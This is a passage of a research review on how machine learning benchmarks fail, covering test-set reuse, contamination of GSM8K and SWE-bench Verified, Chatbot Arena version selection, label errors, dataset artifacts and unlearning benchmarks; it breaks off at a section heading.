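Suppose a test has 10,000 items, a system gets each one right or wrong, and researchers want to know the true accuracy of 1,000 systems. Assume that the items are independent random draws from the population the researchers care about, and that developers finished all 1,000 systems before seeing any scores. Write $n$ for the number of items and $k$ for the number of systems. For a single system, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the measured error $\hat{R}$ misses the true error $R$ by $\varepsilon$ or more:

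$$P\left(|\hat{R}-R|\ge\varepsilon\right)\le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}.$$

The chance of misjudging at least one of $k$ systems by that much is at most $k$ times as large. Setting this total to 5 percent and solving for $\varepsilon$ gives

$$\varepsilon=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2k/0.05)}{2n}}=\sqrt{\frac{\ln 40{,}000}{20{,}000}}\approx 0.023.$$

With 95 percent confidence, all 1,000 measured accuracies lie within about 2.3 points of their true values. Because the number of systems, $k$, is inside a logarithm, the margin grows very slowly, from 1.4 points for one system to 3.0 for a million.

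The calculation is no longer valid once a developer uses one score to decide what to try next. *Quantitative Overfitting Management for Human-in-the-loop ML Application Development with ease.ml/meter* (2019) gives the same formula with this warning. The safe alternative is a fresh test set for every system, which would take 10 million items in this example. Yet Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) stress in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* that data analysis normally proceeds by trial and error, with analysts forming new hypotheses after seeing earlier results.

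For a test with two possible answers, the worst-case error then grows like $\sqrt{k/n}$, a result that Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019) review in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*. With $k = 1{,}000$ systems and $n = 10{,}000$ items, that is $\sqrt{0.1}$, or about 0.32, so the error could be around 30 points. This is only a rough figure because the formula leaves out a constant.

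Someone who knows nothing about the task can overfit a test by a large margin. Suppose every item is a yes-or-no question, and a contestant submits 1,000 files of coin flips. By chance, most files score slightly above or below 50 percent. The contestant reverses every answer in the files that scored below 50 percent, which raises the average to about 50.4 percent, and then answers each question by majority vote among the files. Because the small advantages add up, the combined answers score about 60 percent on this test, though they would score about 50 percent on any other. Developers who keep and combine whichever models score best are doing something similar, though they start with real models and usually mean no harm.

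### New pictures, nearly the same order

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, looked for this damage by building new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet after almost ten years of heavy use. They drew new pictures from the original sources and copied the original labelling procedures. Two graduate students played the part of CIFAR-10's paid student labellers, and crowd workers checked the pictures for ImageNet. The new test sets had 2,000 and 10,000 pictures. These are some of the results:

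| Test | Model | Original accuracy (%) | New accuracy (%) | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PyramidNet with AutoAugment | 98.4 | 95.5 | 1 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-110 | 93.5 | 85.2 | 23 | 24 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random features | 85.6 | 73.1 | 31 | 31 |
| ImageNet | PNASNet | 82.9 | 72.2 | 1 | 3 |
| ImageNet | NASNet | 82.5 | 72.2 | 4 | 1 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 78.3 | 67.0 | 21 | 21 |
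| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5 | 44.0 | 64 | 64 |

Every model lost accuracy, by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. To find out why, Recht and colleagues split the change in a model's error rate $L$ into three parts. If $S$ is the old test set, $D$ the population it came from, and $S'$ and $D'$ their new counterparts, then

$$L_S-L_{S'}=(L_S-L_D)+(L_D-L_{D'})+(L_{D'}-L_{S'}).$$

The first part is test-set overfitting, the second is a difference in difficulty between the two populations, and the third is chance, which could account for only about a point. Recht and colleagues used the trend across models to tell overfitting from difficulty. Later models had had more opportunity to adapt to the old pictures, so overfitting should have made their scores fall furthest. But the better models fell less. The fitted lines were

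$$\text{CIFAR-10: } a_{\text{new}}=1.69\,a_{\text{old}}-72.7, \qquad \text{ImageNet: } a_{\text{new}}=1.11\,a_{\text{old}}-20.2,$$

where $a$ is accuracy in percent, so each point gained on the old test was worth more than a point on the new one. Recht and colleagues concluded that their new pictures were slightly harder. When they kept only the easiest candidates for the ImageNet set, the models nearly regained their original scores. Their argument can't rule out overfitting that inflated every model equally, but that would not have changed the order.

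The ranking was less reliable among the best models. The top ImageNet model came third on the new pictures, and the fourth came first. Labelling mistakes were also becoming a problem. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) rescored models on the original pictures with new, more careful labels. Accuracy on the old labels tracked accuracy on the new ones closely among the weaker half of the models, but less closely among the stronger half. Several models agreed with the new labels more often than the old labels did, so a further gain on the old test could mean that a model had learned to reproduce the old labels' mistakes.

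The ranking of models also held in *ImageNot* (2024), for which Salaudeen and Hardt gathered deliberately different pictures from a huge web collection by matching captions to category names, without human labellers. Recht's team had rerun finished models, but Salaudeen and Hardt trained nine well-known designs from scratch, with the same tuning budget for each. Accuracy ranged from about 40 to 60 percent, compared with 57 to 85 percent on ImageNet. Designs spread that widely are easier to rank than the close rivals at the top of a leaderboard. Earlier researchers who trained ImageNet designs on small, older datasets had found less consistent rankings, so dataset size may matter.

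### A hundred and twenty contests

Kaggle, a platform for machine learning contests, lets researchers measure overfitting without the complication of harder items. It usually splits each test set at random into a public part and a private part. Contestants see their scores on the public part throughout the contest, and Kaggle picks the winner using the private part, which they have had no chance to tune to. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared the two scores in 120 contests.

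In the 34 contests scored by accuracy, the average gap between public and private scores was mostly within 2 points, and the private score was higher about as often as the public one. The five contests with larger gaps all had unusual test data. One split was not random, one contest used recordings from only seven people, and three had a public or private set of between 90 and 209 items. A contest with 35,247 submissions showed no sign of overfitting, though its public set had almost 250,000 items.

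Roelofs and colleagues did find traces of overfitting. In one large contest, public scores were about a point higher than private ones among the top tenth of submissions. Gaps too large to be due to chance were also more common among top submissions than among teams' first attempts, as expected if people were slowly adapting to the public items. The researchers suggest 10,000 test items as a reasonable minimum. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) likewise finds that public and private scores generally rise together, with considerable variance.

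Kaggle's contest rules discourage overfitting. Blum and Hardt, who proposed a stricter way of releasing scores in *The Ladder* (2015), note that Kaggle limits how often people can submit and how precisely it reports scores. Contestants also know that hidden data will decide the prize. In a 2014 contest on detecting the Higgs boson, with nearly 2,000 participants, one team adjusted its settings semi-automatically to raise its public score. It led the public ranking but finished eighth on the hidden data, according to *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020). Researchers who publish results on a public benchmark face no similar check unless someone later builds a new test set.

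### Why the worst case did not happen

Sharing a test set may cause less overfitting than expected because researchers mostly build similar models. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared all 2,145 pairs among 66 ImageNet models. On average, two models were both right or both wrong on 85 percent of pictures, compared with the 62 percent expected if their mistakes were independent. If a test set happens to contain many pictures that are easy for one model, they are probably easy for the others too, so testing a thousand similar models gives far fewer than a thousand separate chances of a lucky score. ImageNet's 50,000 test pictures are enough to measure the accuracy of about 257,000 models to within one percentage point, provided nobody chooses the models by their test scores. Allowing for similarity roughly quadruples that number.

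Similarity between models helps rankings even more than it helps scores, because luck that two models share cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. Suppose two models are each about 75 percent accurate on 10,000 items. If their mistakes are independent, the standard error of the difference between their scores is about 0.61 points. If they are both right or both wrong on 85 percent of items, the standard error is about 0.39 points.

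Tests with more possible answers are also harder to overfit. Feldman and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, the number of submissions needed for a given amount of overfitting grows at least in proportion to the number of classes. They then tried to overfit ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, by starting from a good model and focusing on the two labels it ranked most likely for each picture. Their best attack used 5,000 submissions and inflated accuracy by about 3 points. At the same ratio of submissions to test items, the earlier calculation gave a worst case of roughly 30 points for a yes-or-no test.

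Researchers also use test scores less cleverly than an attacker would. Many check only whether they have beaten the previous record, which reveals little about the individual items. Mania and colleagues think several of these explanations probably work together. All of them concern information that reaches developers through scores, so they don't apply to a model trained on the test questions and answers.

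### A fresh copy of a mathematics test

*Contamination* means that test items, or close copies of them, are in a model's training data. It can happen unintentionally, because most benchmarks are on the web. It differs from legitimate practice at a type of question, which Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues measured, because a contaminated model may answer one item correctly but be unable to solve a similar one.

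OpenAI published GSM8K, a set of math word problems, in 2021. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) had people write 1,205 new problems in the same style, called GSM1k, and at first kept them private. They checked that the new problems were no harder. People shown four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 22 percent of the time, when guessing would give 20 percent. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.1 old problems or 4.4 new ones. Two language models that predate GSM8K also did about equally well on both sets.

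Some newer models scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems. Nearly every size and version of the Phi and Mistral families did worse, while the leading models of the time, including versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini, showed little or no drop. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K's test problems tended to have larger drops, but the relationship was moderate (a squared rank correlation of 0.36), so memorisation probably explains only part of the drop. Several little-known models near the top of a public leaderboard did substantially worse on the new problems.

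Even the affected models had learned some mathematics. Phi-2 dropped 6 points but still solved more than half of the new problems. The result is worse than Recht's for ranking models, however. A model's old ImageNet score predicted its new one almost exactly, whereas two models with the same old GSM8K score could differ by several points on new problems, depending on who had trained them.

Zhang and colleagues suggest two reasons why the leading models' scores did not drop. The developers may have removed test items from the training data more carefully, or the models may have been good enough to solve the new problems even if they had seen the old ones. The researchers lean towards the second explanation because Mistral's largest model was the only one in its family whose score did not drop, and Mistral is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone. If they are right, contamination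 does little harm on problems that are easy for a model and much more on those at the limit of its ability.

### How SWE-bench Verified lost its standing

Programming tests for leading models provide more recent evidence. In SWE-bench, a model must fix a reported bug in one of 12 open-source Python projects. It passes if its fix satisfies hidden tests that the project's programmers wrote for their own solution. OpenAI had engineers review 1,699 of these tasks, published the best 500 in August 2024 as SWE-bench Verified, and helped make it a standard part of model announcements. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it and advised others to do the same.

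OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons, the first of which is faulty tasks. At least six engineers examined each of 138 tasks that the model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and 59.4 percent of the tasks had serious flaws. Some tests, for example, required a specific function name that was not in the instructions. The flawed tasks number about 82, or 16 percent of the benchmark. If no model could pass them honestly, the highest honest score would be about 84 percent, and the record had already reached 80.9 percent.

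The second is contamination. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One depended on a parameter called "edit_only", which the instructions did not require, and the model's written reasoning included the fact that the parameter had appeared in a later version of the software. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per task. In some cases, each of the three could reproduce the original repair or details of the task description word for word. Because GPT-5 had access to the solutions and might have revealed them, OpenAI used another model to check the strongest examples for leaks. OpenAI does not report how many of the 500 tasks each model remembered or how much this raised its score.

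OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. Contamination seemed rarer on it, and no model produced a complete repair from memory. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. OpenAI then audited that benchmark too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 percent of the tasks are broken and withdraws the recommendation. At 80.3 percent, the best model must have passed dozens of broken tasks. That does not prove it remembered the answers, because some tests were too loose to catch an incomplete repair.

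### Picking the best of many on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena seemed to avoid these problems by having no fixed test items. Visitors type any question they like, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The organisers, now called LMArena, turn the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, which on the Arena's scale gives

$$P(i \text{ beats } j)=\frac{1}{1+10^{(\beta_j-\beta_i)/400}},$$

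where $\beta$ is a model's score. A lead of 50 points means winning about 57 percent of the time.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed about two million of these contests and found that some companies could test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best. Meta tested 27 versions in the month before it released Llama 4. In a simulation, the best of 20 versions scored about 50 points above the average version, though a summary box in the paper still gives an increase of about 100 points from only 10 versions.

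LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the simulation's result depends on an arbitrary assumption about the spread of scores. If scores follow a normal distribution, the best of 20 averages about 1.9 standard deviations above the mean, so a gain of 50 points implies a standard deviation of about 27. Some of that spread may be real differences between versions, and LMArena considers helping a company find its best version part of a benchmark's job. Only the part due to luck in the votes is error. LMArena puts this at about 11 points for the best of 50 versions with 3,000 votes each, and says it shrinks as visitors cast new votes after release.

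Singh and colleagues also tried the strategy on the real Arena. They entered two identical copies of one model, which scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them. LMArena replies that the identical copies' margins of error, about 20 points either way, overlap. They do, and margins that wide are why it helps to be able to discard the lower score. The best of 27 identical copies would on average score about 20 points too high until new votes corrected it.

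Private testing also gives companies more of the visitors' questions. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all Arena data. When they increased the share of Arena data in a model's fine-tuning from zero to 70 percent, its win rate on ArenaHard, a related test, rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent, with limited benefit on other tasks. LMArena points out that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions graded by a language model, so the experiment does not measure how much a model would gain on the Arena itself.

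Both sides have an interest in the outcome, since most of the lead researchers worked for Cohere, which enters its own models on the leaderboard that LMArena runs. LMArena says any company may test as many versions as capacity allows, and that its policy on unreleased models has been public since March 2024. It promised that if a company had tested more than ten versions at once, it would mark the score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in. The programmer Simon Willison thought LMArena's first public replies missed the main point, which was that the discarded scores would have helped people judge how consistently a company builds good models.

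### When an order survives

As with labelling errors, inflation from reuse threatens a ranking mainly when it is uneven. If $a$ is a system's true accuracy, $b$ the amount by which reuse or contamination inflates its score, and $\hat{a}$ the result, then for two systems

$$\hat{a}_1-\hat{a}_2=(a_1-a_2)+(b_1-b_2)+\text{chance}.$$

The test ranks two systems correctly when the true lead is larger than the other two terms combined. In the ImageNet era, everyone trained on the same pictures and learned about the test mainly from its scores, so $b_1$ and $b_2$ were probably small and similar. A large test set and similar models also kept the chance term small. Under those conditions, thousands of attempts did little harm to the ranking, except among systems a fraction of a point apart.

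With language models, $b$ depends on what a company's training data happened to contain and how many versions of its model it tested. On GSM8K, $b$ ranged from about zero to 8 points, enough to reverse the order of most neighbours on a leaderboard but not to put a weak model above a strong one. Giving every model the same practice before a test, as Hardt proposes, would even out familiarity with the type of question but would not remove one model's memory of particular answers.

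OpenAI's audits don't show whether contamination changed the order of the leading models on SWE-bench Verified, since models from all three companies had memorized some tasks. Researchers could settle this by building new tasks the same way, from fixes programmers made after the models' training data ended, and discarding the faulty ones. If the models kept their order on the new tasks, contamination would have inflated the scores without changing the ranking. If each company's models moved up or down together, as the Phi and Mistral families did on GSM1k, the old ranking would partly have reflected what each company had trained on.

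## How long flaws stood in other subfields

OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified eighteen months after publishing it. Researchers rarely abandon a faulty test that quickly. In at least five other subfields, they relied for years on a standard test or procedure whose flaw someone could have found much earlier by running a simple classifier, looking at the images again or tuning an old method properly.

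### Answers without the question

In *natural language inference*, a system reads one sentence, the premise, and decides whether a second sentence, the hypothesis, must be true, might be true or cannot be true. The Stanford Natural Language Inference dataset (SNLI), a popular test of this skill, appeared in 2015 with about 550,000 sentence pairs. The premises were photo captions, and crowd workers wrote three hypotheses for each caption, one per possible answer.

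Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained an off-the-shelf text classifier on the hypotheses without the premises. It got 67 percent of the test items right, compared with 34 percent for always choosing the most common answer. This was possible because the workers had taken shortcuts when writing the hypotheses. To contradict a caption, they often used "nobody" or "no", or said that someone was sleeping. To write something that might be true, they tended to add a reason or a purpose, which made those hypotheses longer. The instructions may have suggested some of these habits. The example they gave for a caption about dogs in a field was "There are animals outdoors", and "animal" and "outdoors" both became signs that a hypothesis was true.

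The best of three leading systems scored 93.4 percent on the items the classifier got right, but only 72.7 percent on the rest. This comparison slightly understates the system's ability, because the wording of the remaining items tends to point to a wrong answer. A score of 72.7 percent is also far better than guessing, so the system had also learned to use the premise.

Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran the same kind of check on ten datasets, using a model given no premises. On six of them, the model did better than always guessing the most common answer. On one, it scored 86.6 percent, while the best published system had scored 80.6. They mention a student course project that had independently found the flaw in SNLI. In 2014, a year before SNLI appeared, Lai and Hockenmaier had already reported that features such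 as negation words were highly predictive of the answers in an older dataset.

Some researchers then changed their practice. *Adversarial NLI* (2019), which introduced a harder test, reported how well models did without the premise. In its two hardest rounds, a model without the premise got about 42 percent right, and a full model trained on the same data got about 43. The paper attributes the small gap to the difficulty of the items. But SNLI remained in use. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) trains a model to rely less on the giveaway words, but still measures accuracy on SNLI. The fault has also reappeared in new data. In *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024), a classifier trained only on SNLI's hypotheses scored 72 percent on SNLI and 88 percent on a test set that GPT-4 wrote.

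### ImageNet's wrong labels

*ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) describes how ImageNet's organisers checked their labels. A trained person labelled 1,500 test pictures, with up to five guesses for each. The organisers then examined the mistakes made by this person and by that year's winning system. They found about five wrong official labels, or 0.3 percent, and called the dataset "encouragingly clean".

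Later estimates of the share of wrong labels are at least twenty times higher than the organisers' estimate. If 6 percent of the labels were wrong, a sample of 1,500 would contain about 90 errors, so chance cannot explain the difference. The organisers' method probably explains it, because they looked for wrong labels only among the pictures where five guesses had missed the official answer. For example, some pictures labelled "tiger cat" show tigers. Anyone whose five guesses included both "tiger" and "tiger cat" would have been marked correct, and nobody would have rechecked the label.

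In *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset* (2024), Kisel, Volkov and colleagues trace many errors to how the organisers collected labels. Crowd workers saw a picture from the web with a suggested label and only had to confirm that the object was there, with no alternative labels to choose from. Judging by a modern model's answers, nearly a quarter of the "tiger cat" training pictures show tigers, which have their own class. The "sunglass" class was supposed to contain lenses for starting fires, but its pictures show sunglasses, which also have their own class.

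People can find errors with less work if a model first selects which labels they should check. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, used a program to flag 5,440 of ImageNet's 50,000 validation pictures, which researchers normally use as a test set. Five crowd workers looked at each flagged picture. For 2,916 of them, or 5.8 percent of the whole set, fewer than three workers accepted the official label. This is a minimum, because nobody checked the unflagged pictures.

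By then others had published evidence of the problem. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) had annotators choose among several candidate labels for 10,000 of the pictures. A month later, *Are we done with ImageNet?* supplied new labels that removed more than half of the mistakes, and concluded that the old ones might be nearing the end of their usefulness. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026), Volkov, Kisel and colleagues relabelled the whole validation set and found that about 12 percent of the original labels were wrong and that a third of the pictures should have had more than one label. They report that most researchers still use the labels from 2012.

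Researchers had one good reason to keep the flawed labels. When Northcutt and colleagues corrected the errors they had found, the ranking of the models did not change. That may no longer be true, because people now compare models that learned in very different ways. GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model, gains 5.1 points under Volkov and colleagues' new labels, while EVA-02, the most accurate of the ten models they tested, gains 0.05. EfficientNetV2 drops from third place to fifth, and SigLIP2, which learned from captions, rises from sixth to fourth. Part of this change comes from accepting several answers for one picture rather than from correcting wrong labels.

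Switching was also hard because there was no agreed replacement. Kisel and colleagues compared earlier attempts to correct the labels and found that more than one group had checked 57 percent of the pictures, but only 33 percent of all the pictures had the same label from every group that checked them. The errors have also spread to newer tests. Volkov and colleagues estimate that at least 436 labels are wrong in the 10,000 new ImageNet pictures that Recht's team collected.

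### New methods against badly tuned old ones

Recommender systems have no single standard dataset, but researchers share a procedure. They hide some of the choices recorded in a public dataset, such as a set of film ratings, and show that a new algorithm predicts those choices better than older ones do. Almost any new algorithm can look like an improvement in this comparison if nobody tunes the older ones properly.

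Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019) first made this case in *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, a September 2019 conference paper. Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues (2019) followed with a longer study, *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research*. They identified 26 papers proposing neural networks for recommendation, from leading conferences between 2015 and 2018, and could rerun 12 with reasonable effort. They kept each paper's data and metrics but tried 50 settings for every older method. Simpler methods could then beat 11 of the 12 networks, and the twelfth was clearly better on only one dataset. One much-cited network took four hours to train on a set of film ratings, while a linear model took about 12 seconds and was more accurate. On another dataset, recommending the most popular items to everyone worked better than any personalised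 method.

Authors had put great effort into tuning their own methods and much less into tuning the competition. They also had a lot of freedom in choosing tests, since the 12 papers used 18 datasets between them. Suppose a new method is no better than an old one, and its inventors try ten independent metrics, each with a 5 percent chance of wrongly showing a significant gain. The chance that at least one does so is

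$$1-0.95^{10}\approx 0.40.$$

A common test would reduce this freedom. Critics of single standards therefore can't assume that a field without one will find its errors sooner.

*Deep metric learning* had common tests and a similar problem. It trains networks to place pictures of the same kind of thing close together, so that a photo of one bird can retrieve others of the same species. Researchers mostly used the same three image collections, of birds, cars and products sold online. Many papers claimed to have more than doubled the accuracy of the contrastive loss, a training method from 2006.

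Musgrave, Belongie and Lim retested 14 methods in *A Metric Learning Reality Check* (2020), using the same network and the same amount of tuning for each and keeping the test pictures out of the tuning. The method from 2006 came first on birds, finding a picture of the right species 68.1 percent of the time. The best newer methods beat it by 3.7 points on cars and 3.1 on products. The shared settings did not suit every method equally. One from 2019 scored poorly at first but caught up with the others when the researchers trained it on larger batches of pictures.

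The old method's bad reputation seems to have come partly from a 2016 paper that used a weak version of it. In training, that version compared only half as many pairs as there were pictures in a batch, or 16 of the 496 possible pairs in a batch of 32. Later authors copied the low scores instead of running the method themselves. Some also started from a stronger network than their rivals had used. The choice of network alone could move the score on birds from 41 to 51 percent before any metric learning. Most authors also tuned their methods on the test pictures, and many reported the best test score they saw during training.

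*Unbiased Evaluation of Deep Metric Learning Algorithms* (2019) had addressed the unfair comparisons a few months earlier, but not the tuning on test images. Some later papers responded to the criticism by adding a second set of results. *Deep Relational Metric Learning* (2021) follows the usual procedure, concedes that readers could question its conclusions, and then repeats the comparison under the stricter rules of Musgrave and colleagues. *Potential Field Based Deep Metric Learning* (2024) does much the same. Two papers can't show how common this practice is, but the 2024 paper still put the old procedure first, four years after the criticism.

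### ROUGE and half-point gains

ROUGE, introduced in 2004, is the counterpart of BLEU for computer-written summaries. It measures how many words and phrases a summary shares with one that a person wrote. Annual summarisation contests also collected human ratings, so anyone could compare those ratings with ROUGE scores. Conroy and Dang did this in 2008, using contests from 2005 to 2007. According to *Revisiting Summarization Evaluation for Scientific Articles* (2016), they found that some systems with high ROUGE scores did not score correspondingly well on language quality or on meeting the reader's request.

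Thirteen years later, in 2021, every paper introducing a new summarisation model at the main language conferences used ROUGE, and 69 percent used no other metric, according to *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022). The claimed gains were usually small. *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics* (2022) surveyed papers from 2020 and 2021 that tested new systems on a popular set of news articles, and found that the best system led the runner-up by an average of 0.49 ROUGE points.

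The choice of software could matter much more than that. In *CiteBench* (2022), switching from one ROUGE program to another raised scores by about 3 points, mainly because the second program removed word endings before looking for matches. As with BLEU, this makes scores copied from earlier papers unreliable. *On the State of German (Abstractive) Text Summarization* (2023) retested published German systems and could reproduce only one score to within half a point.

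### Counting the years

Nobody recorded when reviewers began to expect each of these tests, so the table starts from the year the test or practice appeared. This makes the first delay somewhat too long. For recommender systems, 2015 is the year of the earliest papers that Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues examined.

| Standard | In use from | Fault published | Delay (years) | Change in practice | Further delay (years) |
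|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 2002 | 2003 | 1 | no longer the main metric by about 2025 | about 22 |
| ROUGE | 2004 | 2008 | 4 | little by 2021 | at least 13 |
| ImageNet labels | 2012 | 2020 | 8 | little by 2026 | at least 6 |
| SNLI | 2015 | 2018 | 3 | partial, from 2019 | 1 |
| Neural recommenders against untuned rivals | 2015 | 2019 | 4 | no clear date | unknown |
| Deep metric learning procedure | 2016 | 2019 | 3 | partial, from 2021 | 2 |

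Researchers typically took three or four years to report a flaw in print. The time from publication to a change in practice varied far more. The two short delays in the last column measure the time to a partial change, because researchers kept using SNLI and the old metric learning procedure.

These figures can't show how often standards go wrong or how long an average fault lasts, because the six cases are well-known failures with a published check and easily traced dates. They leave out tests whose faults nobody found and tests whose designers fixed a problem before anyone wrote a paper about it. A test from 2023 also can't yet show a delay of eight years. Reviews of the subject have a similar bias. Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, gathered about 100 critiques by starting from well-cited ones and following the citations, a method more likely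 to find famous faults than tests that worked.

Some flaws are found quickly. A popular test of answering questions about pictures appeared in 2015, and by 2016 two research groups had shown that leading systems were exploiting biases in its data. SWE-bench Verified is the better example of quick correction. OpenAI had the staff to audit it and could stop reporting scores without persuading anyone else, whereas ImageNet's critics had to persuade thousands of authors and reviewers.

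### Faults nobody looked for and faults people knew about

SNLI's fault went unnoticed because few people thought to hide the premise, although the check needed only a standard text classifier. Tests should be routinely checked for this kind of fault before they become popular, so Poliak and colleagues urged that reports on new datasets include the score of a model that sees only the hypothesis. Running a check isn't enough, however, since the one ImageNet's organisers used could not detect the most common errors.

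Metric learning researchers already knew that they should not tune on test data. Musgrave and colleagues call this rule one of the "most basic commandments of machine learning". Recommender researchers had a warning too, because a 2009 study in the neighbouring field of information retrieval had reported that years of published improvements had not accumulated, in large part because of weak baselines. But in both fields, nobody knew how much of the reported progress came from these flaws until someone reran the old methods.

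Specific evidence of flaws in BLEU and ROUGE was already in print, but most authors kept using them. Reiter (2020), in *Why do we still use 18-year old BLEU?*, rejects the explanation that researchers stayed with BLEU because it had been studied so thoroughly, partly because ROUGE was just as dominant with much weaker evidence behind it. Reiter suspects instead that many researchers want a scoring function, like the one in a computer game, and don't much mind whether the score means anything. Researchers who have learned to work with one metric would then resist a new one. This is a guess about motives, and authors who needed to compare their results with older papers would have behaved in the same way. Under either explanation, another paper about the metric's faults would change little unless conferences, reviewers or contest organisers also changed what they asked authors to report.

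A fault can also be little known at first and then persist after corrections are available. Until 2020, few people knew how many of ImageNet's labels were wrong, and better checks could have helped. Since then, researchers have had several sets of corrected labels, but most have kept using the old ones.

How long a flaw stood is a poor guide to how much harm it did. ImageNet's errors went unmeasured the longest, but correcting them did not change the ranking of the older models. The faults in metric learning stood for only about three years before anyone published them, but in that time they made progress look rapid. Most of that apparent progress disappeared when someone tested the old methods fairly.

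## Unlearning: the case for one toolkit and what its scores miss

Research on unlearning has moved faster than most of these fields, where critics arrived years after a test had become standard. Its two most popular tests, a toolkit that combines them and several detailed critiques of them all date from 2024 to 2026. *Unlearning* means changing a trained model so that chosen training data or knowledge no longer affects it. Someone may have a legal right to have personal data deleted, a publisher may object to the use of its books, or a developer may want to remove knowledge that could help people build weapons. Retraining a large language model without the material usually costs too much, so researchers look for cheaper ways to alter the existing model.

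### A model that never saw the data

Suppose a hospital has trained a language model on its patients' messages, and one patient withdraws consent. The ideal result is the model the hospital would have had if it had never used that patient's messages. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs*, give a formal version. Let $F$ be the *forget set*, the material to remove, and $R$ the *retain set*, the rest of the training data. If $\Theta'$ is the unlearned model and $\Theta_R$ is a *retrained model*, trained on $R$ alone, the requirement is

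$$\text{Dist}\left(\mathcal{L}(\Theta'),\,\mathcal{L}(\Theta_R)\right)\le\tau.$$

Training involves randomness, so $\mathcal{L}$ is the probability distribution over the models it could produce. Dist measures the difference between two such distributions, using either the models' parameters or their answers, and $\tau$ is the largest difference allowed.

By this standard, a model can forget too much as well as too little. If someone asked about the patient, the retrained model would probably guess, so an unlearned model that refuses to answer or produces nonsense does not match it. If other patients' messages contain the same facts, the retrained model would learn them from those messages, so the unlearned model should retain them.

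### How TOFU, MUSE and WMDP keep score

TOFU, a benchmark from 2024, makes the comparison with a retrained model practical. It consists of 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors. Researchers fine-tune a model on all of them and then try to remove 1, 5 or 10 percent of the authors. Because the authors are invented, a model can learn about them only from this data, and fine-tuning a second copy without the unwanted ones takes little compute.

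TOFU's main measure starts from the *truth ratio*, which Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*, write as

$$R_{\text{truth}}=\frac{\frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{\hat a\in\mathcal{A}}P(\hat a\mid q)^{1/|\hat a|}}{P(\tilde a\mid q)^{1/|\tilde a|}}.$$

Here $q$ is a question, $\tilde a$ is a rephrased correct answer, and $\mathcal{A}$ is a set of wrong answers with similar wording. The exponents keep long answers from scoring low just because they have more words. Suppose that, after this adjustment, a model assigns the correct answer a probability of 0.6 and the wrong ones 0.12 on average. The ratio is 0.2, a sign that the model has learned the answer. A model that was not trained on text about the author might assign 0.30 and 0.27, for a ratio of 0.9.

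A single ratio could be due to chance, so TOFU calculates the ratio for every question in the forget set, for both the unlearned and the retrained model. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test then compares the two sets of ratios by finding the largest gap between their cumulative distributions. The test's p-value is the *forget quality*. A value near 1 means the test detects no difference between the models, and a tiny value means they clearly differ. Researchers often report the base-10 logarithm of the p-value, for which the best score is 0.

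MUSE uses news articles and books. It tests whether an unlearned model can still continue a passage word for word and answer questions about it. Both tests are scored with ROUGE, a word-matching measure from research on summaries, and lower scores are better. For privacy, MUSE uses a *membership inference attack*, which guesses from a model's confidence whether a text was in its training data, and compares the attack's success on the unlearned model and a retrained one. Three further checks cover the model's other abilities, large removal requests and repeated requests.

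WMDP contains 3,668 multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. It has no retrained model for comparison. A method does well if accuracy on these questions falls to about 25 percent, the level expected from guessing among four options, while accuracy on MMLU's general questions stays high.

### Two tests in a third of the papers

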